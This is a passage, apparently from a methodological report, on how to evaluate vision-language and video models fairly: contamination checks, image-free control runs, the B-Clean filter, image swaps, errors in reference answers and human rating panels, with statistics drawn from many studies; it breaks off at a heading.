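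The detector found no overlap in nine datasets and a median overlap of 2.2%. Overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with an overlap of 12.1%. On Country211, which asks where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images overlapped but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Dividing each gain by the overlap gives *m* − *a*, the advantage on a duplicated image, which was about 5 points for Birdsnap and 1 point for Country211. The team attributes the small gain on Country211 to the captions CLIP trained on, which often didn't mention the location.

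The team could not check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images. The duplicated images may also have been easier or harder than the others. On Kinetics-700, a video dataset, CLIP was about 20 points less accurate on the duplicates, many of which were black frames between scenes. Such differences could hide a real benefit from contamination.

A search for duplicates also does not measure how much CLIP gained from training on similar images. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gives some idea of how CLIP performs without such images. The training data contained almost nothing like these digits, and CLIP scored 88%, less than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of unfamiliar data and instead relies on training data so varied that few things are unfamiliar. They also admitted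 that, while developing CLIP, they had repeatedly checked it against full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples.

### Counting concepts in the training data

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measures how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appeared in training. It covers 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks. For classification, the concepts are the category names. For finding images from captions, finding captions from images, and generating images, they are mostly the nouns in the captions or prompts.

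The team then counted each concept in five public training sets of 3 million to 400 million image–caption pairs. A program reduced every caption's words to their dictionary forms and listed the captions that contained each one. An image-tagging model, RAM++, tagged the same concepts in the pictures. A pair counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture, because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the training set, the two had no concept in common.

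The study covered 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. In nearly every comparison, performance followed a log-linear relation,

performance ≈ *α* + *β* log₁₀ *f*

where *f* is the number of training pairs containing the concept, and *α* and *β* depend on the model and the task. Performance therefore rises by the same amount each time *f* grows tenfold. If a model recognises concepts with 100 training pairs 40% of the time and *β* is 10 points, it needs 1,000 pairs to reach 50%, 10,000 to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%. This is the "exponential data" of the title.

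Common concepts might have more training images that look like the test images. To check this, the team used a model trained on a collection of 200 million images with the 50 million most similar to the test sets removed. Its accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. The relation also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a very different mix of concepts.

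The team built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, with about 130,000 images. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for better models.

These results are strong evidence that a high average score on common concepts is a poor guide to performance on rare ones. They are weaker evidence that a concept's frequency in the training data causes the difference, because they compare different concepts, and common ones may be easier to recognise for other reasons. The results also don't imply that any test image leaked into training. Udandarao and colleagues say that the models' performance does not amount to zero-shot generalisation. That is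 right in the oldest sense of the term, but CLIP's results are still zero-shot as Radford and colleagues defined it.

### New combinations of familiar things

Counting single concepts leaves open whether a model can combine them in new ways. Two studies from 2025 point in different directions.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2024 study, tested CLIP models on images and captions that combined objects never seen together in training. The models found the right image for these captions about as often as for familiar combinations, and did only slightly worse at finding captions for images. The geometric mean of the objects' training frequencies predicted success, so one rare object lowered the expected success of the whole combination. For example, if one object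 appeared a million times in training and another 100 times, the mean is 10,000.

This is real generalisation, though the test for novelty was lenient. A scene with five objects counted as new if those five had never appeared together, even if every pair of them had.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured pairs directly. If *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the frequencies of two words in the training captions and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the frequency of both together, their pointwise mutual information is

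PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

which is high for words that occur together more often than chance would produce. Dividing by the separate frequencies prevents rare words from explaining the result. Qu and Xie generated images for 200,000 pairs and asked CLIP to name one object in each. It was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. In LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images, accuracy on questions about photographs and about text in images also rose with PMI.

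The two results are compatible because CLIP can handle a combination that was not in its training data, but does better when the objects usually appear together. In a commercial comparison, a test of familiar objects in familiar settings therefore favours whichever model trained on more of those settings, even if neither trained on the test items.

### Are video models zero-shot reasoners?

In September 2025, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the much broader claim, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, that Google's video generator Veo 3 could do many things nobody had explicitly trained it to do. They gave Veo 3 an image and an instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze, and checked whether the resulting video solved the task. The tests covered 62 types of task judged by eye and seven measured more formally. They used "zero-shot" to mean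 that an instruction replaced task-specific training or extra components.

Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 14% chance per attempt would produce Veo 3's result, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. (If some mazes were harder than others, the average chance must have been higher.) The result therefore shows that Veo 3 can solve such mazes, but not that it does so reliably, a distinction the team also draws.

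A model "not explicitly trained" for a task may still have seen plenty of relevant training data. When the team asked Veo 3 to mark the separate objects in a picture, it scored 0.74 with a green background and 0.66 with a white one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team suggested that the difference might come from green screens, which are common in video production. Veo's API also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and the team thought that this language model, rather than Veo, had probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. To rule this out for mazes and two other tasks, they checked that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the image alone.

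Other groups soon tested the claim. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 59 tasks to six video models and generated six videos per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each video from 0 to 4. The best model, OpenAI's Sora 2, averaged 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Guo and colleagues concluded that such models were "not yet reliable" as standalone reasoners. They averaged over all attempts, while the DeepMind team often counted the best of ten, so the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

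The newer tests also distinguished a video's visual quality from its correctness. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the video model Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality but reached the right result only 1.6% of the time.

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 27 tasks, including mazes, knots and sorting objects. The team multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules along the way. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, while Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Video models could therefore now solve some of these tasks, but the absolute scores depend partly on task selection, because the team kept a task only if at least one existing model solved an easy example and at least one failed.

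He and colleagues also redrew some realistic scenes as line art without changing the underlying puzzle. This changed the models' ranking, and the open-weight models were especially sensitive to the style. A model can thus fail a reasoning test because the pictures are unfamiliar, and a developer who has trained on pictures in the test's style gains an advantage that has little to do with reasoning.

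### A specialist against a general model

PathChat was trained on hundreds of thousands of pathology instructions before its developers compared it with GPT-4V. Both models were zero-shot in the GPT-3 paper's sense if no test item was in either model's training data and neither prompt contained a worked example, even though PathChat had been trained extensively on the same kind of question.

This comparison is arguably unfair. A specialist model learns about the field, but it also learns which questions its developers tend to ask, how long an answer they expect and what images from their scanners look like. The advantage is greatest when the same team writes the training instructions and the test.

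Qu and Xie found an example of how narrow such learning can be. They pasted small pictures of other objects into ImageNet photographs, and CLIP was about 10 points less accurate when the pasted object was not usually seen with the main one. Training CLIP on photographs edited in this way reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs. But on the generated images, which tested the same weakness in another form, this training made almost no difference compared with training on unedited photographs.

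One defense of comparing a specialist model with a commercial one is that users care which system works. A hospital that wants help with tissue slides has no reason to ignore the specialist model's training, since that training is what it would be paying for. Removing it for the comparison would mean testing a product that nobody offers. The commercial model's owner was also free to train on pathology, and may have done so.

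Both arguments are sound, but they concern different conclusions. The reply supports "this is the better product for this task", if the test resembles the users' work. Training on similar data does not weaken that conclusion. The objection applies to "this model has better general ability", which requires the lead to extend to tasks that the developers did not prepare for. Wording such as "reads documents better" or "understands medical images better" makes it easy to confuse the first conclusion with the second.

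Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested that step directly in programming. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, they examined models that other teams had tuned for SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported problems in real software. Of the 500 problems in its standard version, 46% come from a single project, Django. Shibaev and colleagues wrote new tasks from Django's code, such as completing a function or repairing a broken one, and the tuned models improved little or not at all on them. The comparison may have been somewhat hard on these models, which had learned to work step by step with software tools and mostly had to do without them here. It still gives good reason not to infer general ability from one benchmark that a model was tuned for.

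### Controls for similar training data

The easiest control is a test that another group built, because its questions won't have the same phrasing habits and choice of images as the specialist model's training data. For example, PathChat+ led Gemini 2.0 Flash by much less on another team's PathMMU than on its developers' own DDxBench, although the two tests also differ in format. An outside test is much less useful if the developers trained on its official training set, so they should state whether they did.

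Testing on data from other institutions, described in the previous section, shows whether a lead depends on familiarity with one hospital's slides or one company's invoices. A lead that persists on that data may still be limited to the specialist's field.

Developers can also help the rival by putting worked examples in the prompt. These show a general model the expected form of the answer, which a specialist has already learned. Brown and colleagues noted that a task without examples can be "unfairly hard" even for people, because they may not know what format is wanted. GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Examples do not always help, so developers should test the rival with and without them and report both scores. They should take the examples from the specialist's training data and use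 separate validation items to choose how many to include.

A stronger version of the comparison tunes the rival on the specialist's training data, if the rival's owner offers fine-tuning. If the owner doesn't, or if the data are confidential, developers can tune a general open-weight model instead. If that model catches up with the specialist, the lead came from the data rather than the specialist's design. This distinction matters to another laboratory deciding whether to copy the design, though it might not matter to a hospital.

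The most informative control is to report results by their distance from the training data, as He and colleagues did with three open-weight video models. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) had argued that video research had many tests but no large training sets for reasoning. It introduced one with about a million examples in an abstract style, along with tuned versions of existing models. He and colleagues sorted their own tasks by how closely each task's structure matched that training data, then compared each model before and after tuning.

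| Model | Matching structure | Partly matching | Not matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 (+40.5) | 17.8 → 34.9 (+17.1) | 29.2 → 35.4 (+6.2) |
| Wan2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 (+13.8) | 17.0 → 20.2 (+3.2) | 25.6 → 22.0 (−3.6) |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 (+9.1) | 18.2 → 23.6 (+5.4) | 15.5 → 19.2 (+3.7) |

The gains shrink with distance for all three models. With only 27 tasks, the smaller differences could be chance, but the drop in Wan2.2's gain from 40.5 to 6.2 points is hard to explain that way. Tuning also lowered Wan2.2's score on tasks that depend on timing, from 37.0 to 25.8.

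Tuning raised Wan2.2's score across all tasks from 21.5 to 41.2, above Sora 2's 36.7 and Veo 3.1's 32.0. A developer could truthfully announce that an open model had beaten two commercial rivals zero-shot. The table shows how much of the improvement came from tasks built like the training data. Readers would need the commercial models' scores on the same three groups to judge whether the lead was general.

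The rival's scores matter because the groups may differ in difficulty. Before tuning, Wan2.2 scored almost twice as high on the tasks with no match as on those with a close match, so its scores after tuning do not alone show what it learned. Comparing the tuned model's lead over the rival in each group largely avoids this problem, since both models are tested on the same tasks. The developers of a document model could divide their test pages into familiar layouts from familiar sources, familiar layouts from new sources, and new layouts, and report their model's lead for each.

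Developers cannot sort items this way for a closed rival, but they can use public data as a rough substitute. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts rare in one web collection tended to be rare in others, so counts from a public collection give some indication of which concepts are rare in a commercial model's training data.

*OODBench* used several image–text matching models to find objects that were unusual in form or out of place in a scene, and people then checked the selection. The ten models tested, both open and closed, did worse on these objects even though they belonged to common categories. However, a method that selects objects because matching models struggle with them will also select some that are just hard to see. A specialist model that keeps its lead on these items has done well on a difficult test, but the items may still be close to its training data.

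## Whether the questions need the image

Training on questions that resemble the test can also teach a model to answer them without using the image. A question needs its image if a model given only the text can do no better than guess. Many questions in multimodal benchmarks don't meet this standard, so a lead on such a benchmark may come from better vision, better use of the text, or both.

### How a model can answer without looking

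A question's wording or answer options can give away the answer. If a question asks what the woman in the photograph is holding over her head to keep off the rain, and the options are an umbrella, a violin, a ladder and a teapot, a model can answer without the photograph. On the exam questions in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), models did better than chance when they received only the answer options. They also generally scored higher without the image than without the question.

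Some questions can also be answered from general knowledge, without the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", to which anyone who has seen a few kitchens can give a good approximate answer.

Finally, a model can learn patterns in a benchmark's answers. Builders often generate questions by filling templates with objects from each scene, which produces such patterns. Brown and colleagues found that more than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about indoor videos, are "2". CV-Bench, a test of counting, position and depth in images, asks which of two objects is closer. "Books" was the right answer to 60 of the 64 questions that involved books, while "bookcase" was never right in the 42 questions that offered it. A model could not infer these patterns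 from general knowledge, but it can learn them from other questions made the same way.

Benchmark developers can fix a leak by rewriting the answer options, but the other two problems may require asking about different objects. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model can guess a dishwasher's size closely without the video. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so their size is much harder to guess.

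### The image-free run

The basic control is to ask the same questions with the images removed. PathChat's developers ran a version of this by giving the model the clinical notes without the slide. Testers then compare the image-free score with chance. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) uses two definitions of chance: 1/*k* for a random choice among *k* options, and the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. If half of all counting answers are "2", an image-free score of 50% is no evidence of knowledge about the scenes.

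In their audit of 18 vision-language benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues gave only the text of every question to five models from different providers, eight times each. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The team removed yes/no questions on which average accuracy exceeded 80% and other questions on which it exceeded 50%. This eliminated 9,465 questions, 40.7% of the total.

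People are not good at spotting questions that can be answered without the image just by reading them. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *VMMU*, collected 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions and tried to keep only those that needed a diagram, chart or other picture. A later check by OpenAI's o3 and then by people found that 7.3% could be answered from the text alone. Yet five closed models averaged 51.5% without the pictures, compared with 25.9% for random guessing. They would get that score if they could answer about 34% of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's image-free answers relied on subject knowledge or on eliminating implausible options. In 253 cases its response included a claim to remember the question, but the team could match only 56 of these to the original exam, so memorised items probably explain little of the score.

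### Describing images that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, examined what commercial models do when the image is missing and nobody tells them. The Stanford team wrote 200 questions, such as "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide", in 20 categories and attached no images. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 reported kidney tissue on the nonexistent slide, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. When the team added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

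GPT-5 also judged the responses, counting each one as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Automatic judges can overcount mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that both of its judges overestimated the rate compared with human labels. But the behaviour is clearly common. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models.

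Models' tendency to answer without asking for the missing image makes image-free runs practical, because a model that always asked for it would produce no score. Two models' image-free scores are comparable only if the models refuse about equally often, so testers should count refusals separately.

Asadi and colleagues next ran four commercial models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, each model's accuracy without the images was 70% to 80% of its accuracy with them, and medical benchmarks had the highest ratios. These ratios are not corrected for chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% on it with the images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of about 71%.

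The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was greater than the improvement from adding them. This is inconsistent with its results for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a test with microscope images. The model answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without the images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, an improvement of 36.7 points.

The instructions also affect how well a model does without the image. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks tested than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. The team concludes that models told to guess become more conservative, so the usual control underestimates how many questions they can answer without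 the image. The request for a reason may also have contributed. Testers can run both versions and report the higher score.

Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without the images on both benchmarks where the team tried it. This suggests that the model had learned something about those public tests during training. On an unpublished in-house benchmark, only the developers' model could have this advantage.

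### B-Clean and lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for comparing models on questions that need the image. Testers first run every model without images. They then remove each question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. The team applied the filter to three models and three benchmarks, including MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions.

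| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The filter removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but it makes no allowance for chance. If *n* models guess independently on a question with *k* options, the probability that at least one is right is

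1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ

With five models and four options, guessing alone would remove 76% of questions. B-Clean would therefore discard as much of a perfect benchmark as it discarded here, even if the five models knew nothing. With the three models the team used, guessing would remove 58% of four-option questions, as in MMMU-Pro, and 49% of five-option questions, as in the other two benchmarks.

The actual removal rates were higher than guessing alone would produce. If the models could answer some questions from the text and guessed independently on the rest, the share they could answer from the text was about 41% for MMMU-Pro, 50% for MedXpertQA-MM and 55% for MicroVQA. Models often favour the same option when they guess, which makes removals by chance rarer and would raise these estimates.

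Chance also affects the scores after filtering. MicroVQA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. The three models scored close to that, and GPT-5.1 scored below it. A model that cannot interpret an image may give the same answer it would have given without one, and B-Clean has removed every question where that answer was right. The filtered scores therefore probably understate how well the models interpret microscope images.

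The ranking changed on two benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. The new gaps between them, 1.1 and 2.0 points, are smaller than their standard errors of about 3 points. GPT-5.1 originally had an 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro. The totals imply that it led by about 11 points on the removed questions and trailed by 1 on the others. That difference is too large to be chance, so its advantage seems to have been confined to questions that some model could answer or guess without the image.

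Other filters reduce the problem by requiring more than one correct answer. Under the 50% threshold that Yuan and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions, guessing would remove about 0.02% of four-option questions if all 40 answers were independent, but about 10% if each model gave the same guess all eight times. *CaptionQA* (2025) asks one text-only model each question ten times, shuffling the options, and removes questions on which its accuracy is at least slightly above chance. Guessing can still meet this threshold, since a model guessing among four options gets at least four of ten right 22% of the time.

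Dang and colleagues also tested a cautious filter, which removed only the 497 questions that all five models answered correctly without the image. If the models were guessing, all five would be right on about one four-option question in a thousand. Average accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.8%, and the models' order stayed the same. However, the filter keeps questions that some models can answer from the text and others cannot, which are the ones that could distort a comparison.

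Yuan and colleagues' rankings also barely changed after they applied all their filters. The new order of 27 models had a correlation of 0.98 with the original, although the average score fell by 20.3%. Text shortcuts may therefore have little effect on rankings when all the models are general-purpose and benefit from the shortcuts about equally. An in-house benchmark is riskier, because one model may have been specially prepared for it.

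### Learning the test's patterns

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without showing it any X-rays. On ReXVQA's private held-out set, it scored higher than all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. Keeping the test questions private did not prevent the model from scoring well without the images, because the public training questions had the same patterns.

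An ordinary image-free run can miss this weakness, because it measures only what a model already knows. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmark designers deliberately train a text-only model on the test and see how much it learns. Their procedure uses cross-validation, so the model never trains on the questions it is about to answer:

1. Remove the images and keep the questions, options and correct answers.
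2. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts.
3. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four parts, then have it answer the fifth.
4. Start again from the original model with a different part left out, until every question has a score.
5. Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before any training.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on a single GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

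| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks built from templates had by far the largest gains. Several VSI-Bench questions may be about the same room, so the model could have learned about that room from questions in the other parts. When the team kept all questions about a room in the same part, the gain was still 17.0 points.

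Training barely improved the model's score on MMMU, although GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably mostly from general knowledge. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), so an image-free test alone would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 points on MMStar.

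A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark has no patterns, since a stronger model might find more. The estimates also vary between runs, from about 13 to 18 points for CV-Bench.

### A lead without a leaked item

Developers of an in-house benchmark often generate training data and test questions with the same software. Even if they keep every test item out of training, their model can learn from the shared question templates that the answer is usually "2", whereas the commercial rival has never been trained on those templates.

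Brown and colleagues reproduced this situation with LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model. They trained it on 10,000 questions about rooms outside the test, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

The team also used hand-written rules to remove 2,768 questions, or 54%, from VSI-Bench, creating a debiased version. One rule removed questions about objects close to the typical size for their category. The table gives scores on both versions, including scores for two models the team did not train for this experiment.

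| Model | Original, with video | Original, no video | Debiased, with video | Debiased, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on the templates | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 | 32.5 | 38.4 | 25.1 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 |

Image-free scores for both models let a reader split a lead into two parts. If *V* is a model's score with images, *B* its image-free score, *D* the developers' model and *R* the rival, then

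*V*_D − *V*_R = (*B*_D − *B*_R) + [(*V*_D − *B*_D) − (*V*_R − *B*_R)]

The developers' model's lead is the sum of its lead without images and how much more it gains from seeing them. On the original benchmark, the trained LLaVA-Video leads InternVL2.5-26B by 11.8 points. Without the videos it leads by 12.2, so it gains 0.4 points less from them than InternVL does. Before training, it was more than 8 points behind. A developer could present this lead as better spatial reasoning, and a contamination check would not detect a problem.

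On the debiased version, the trained model leads by 10.3 points. It leads by 6.9 points without the videos, and the other 3.4 come from its larger gain when the videos are included, so some of the lead may be visual. Debiasing raised the trained model's gain from video from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gain at 12.4, so the smaller size of the test does not explain the increase. But the team acknowledges that shortcuts remain, and the debiased version has a different mix of question types.

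Cambrian-S is closer to an in-house comparison, because several of VSI-Bench's creators also built it. It has the highest image-free score of the seven models the team tested. On the original benchmark, it leads InternVL2.5-26B by 20.8 points with the videos and 14.4 without them. On the debiased version, it leads by 19.9 points with the videos but only 7.2 without them. A reader who saw only the original image-free scores might have dismissed most of Cambrian-S's lead, even though most of it remained after debiasing removed the easiest shortcuts.

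Testers need to run this control on both the developers' model and its commercial rivals. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on questions written to require the image. Without it, the scores of six open models fell to between 1% and 9%, which is good evidence that those models need the image to answer. The team did not run the control on the commercial models, which may know enough to answer more of the questions without the image. Running it on them is easy, and usually cheaper than sending the image with the question.

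Developers can also publish more than each model's totals with and without the image. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts the questions that a model got right both with and without the image, only with it, only without it, and in neither case. The third count shows where the image led a model away from the correct answer, which the difference between the two totals doesn't show.

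### What an image-free score misses

A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. For example, it might read a refrigerator's height from the video and use a typical height only when the video is missing. The equation above therefore divides a lead arithmetically without showing how the model reaches its answers, and the first part can include questions that the developers' model would normally answer from the image. A low image-free score is also ambiguous, because the model may have refused to answer or been unable to guess. Even a large gain from images can come from an irrelevant clue, such as a mark left by a particular scanner.

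Replacing the image is a more direct test than removing it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked open-weight models 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a particular finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was sometimes the same and sometimes the opposite. A perfect reader would change its answer exactly when the correct answer changed.

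| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, opposite finding | Correct answers changed, same finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

The first three models use the X-rays, though they kept about half of their correct answers when the evidence pointed the other way. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so it was responding to something other than the finding. MedGemma 27B, a text-only model, beat both LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4 with a score of 55.3%. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

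For the same models, the results of removing the X-rays would be confusing on their own. Without the X-rays, Gemma 4 declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL kept 64.3% of its correct answers, which could suggest that it rarely used the X-rays, but the swaps show that its answers did depend on them.

Developers could use swaps on their own benchmarks, for example by pairing a question about an invoice total with a second invoice that has the same layout but a different total. Lotfinia and colleagues tested only open-weight models, but a swap requires just a new image and a second request, so developers can also run it on a commercial rival through its API.

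## Human checking of answers and grades

The controls described so far depend on correct reference answers and fair grading of the models' outputs. Some people check the reference answers, usually before anyone runs a model, and others grade the outputs. Developers can do one of these jobs carefully and the other badly.

### Wrong reference answers

In the audit by Yuan and colleagues, about 18% of the harder items were defective, some because the reference answer was wrong. Wrong reference answers can change a ranking, but only if they affect the models differently. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound items, and *w* how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Then

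score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *ew*

If both models match wrong reference answers at the same rate, *w*, errors in the references shrink the better model's lead but cannot reverse it. Suppose instead that a commercial rival gets 90% of the items with correct references right and matches 10% of the wrong references, while the developers' model gets 86% right and matches 40%. If 5% of the references are wrong, the rival still leads by 86.0% to 83.7%. If 18% are wrong, the developers' model leads by 77.7% to 75.6%.

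If the same contractors wrote the reference answers and labelled a model's training data, the model would learn their mistakes and could match that many wrong references. Yuan and colleagues' rankings of general-purpose models barely changed after all their filters, so rankings probably rarely reverse when no model shares a source of errors with the benchmark. Shared errors are a greater risk with in-house benchmarks.

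Correcting errors can also bias a comparison, because developers naturally look first at the items their own model failed. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong references, and the developers' model matches 15 of them. A review of its failures will find the other 35 but miss those 15, for which the model wrongly gets credit. If the rival answered 12 of the 15 correctly, correcting those 15 as well would move the gap by 27 items, or 2.7 points, in the rival's favour.

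It is fairer to check every item, or at least every item on which the models disagree, without telling the checkers which model gave which answer. Checking a random sample takes less work and gives an estimate of the error rate *e*. If checkers find 10 errors in 200 items, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%.

### How to run a panel of raters

A generated video has no reference answer, so developers usually show people two models' outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. The raters should not know which model made which output, a precaution called blinding. Blinding can fail even when the names are hidden, as it did when the pathologists evaluating PathChat could recognise GPT-4V by its refusals.

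The left-right order of the videos should also be random, because raters who cannot decide may choose the one on the left. If this happens in one comparison out of ten and the developers' model is always on the left, its net win rate rises by 10 points.

A single rater may also have unusual tastes. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes a video generator from the Chinese company StepFun, which built its own test from 128 prompts by real users. Three raters compared its videos with those of a commercial model, with the names hidden. On the 122 prompts that the rival accepted, one rater gave StepFun's model 36 wins and 51 losses, another 67 and 45, and the third 55 and 45. With only one of these raters, StepFun could have reported a clear win or a clear loss.

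Agreement between raters is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *AxE* (2026), a benchmark for video models, an AI judge agreed with people on 87% of 578 pairs of events, and kappa was 0.72. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 54%. Chance agreement is higher when one side nearly always wins. Two raters who each preferred the same side 87.5% of the time, but otherwise voted at random, would agree on 78% of comparisons.

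For scores on a scale, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the outputs and not from the raters. In *OPOR-Bench*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three experts grade AI-written reports on public opinion. The correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for most factual criteria but only 0.62 to 0.68 for the quality of the reports' suggestions. The experts had designed the scoring criteria themselves, so outsiders might have agreed less.

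High agreement among raters does not rule out bias, because raters who follow the same slanted instructions will agree with one another. When developers run the test themselves, they usually recruit the raters, define what "better" means, and decide which ratings to reject. They can reduce the risk of bias by having an outside firm run the panel, setting the instructions beforehand, and publishing the outputs so others can repeat the ratings.

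### Movie Gen Video Bench

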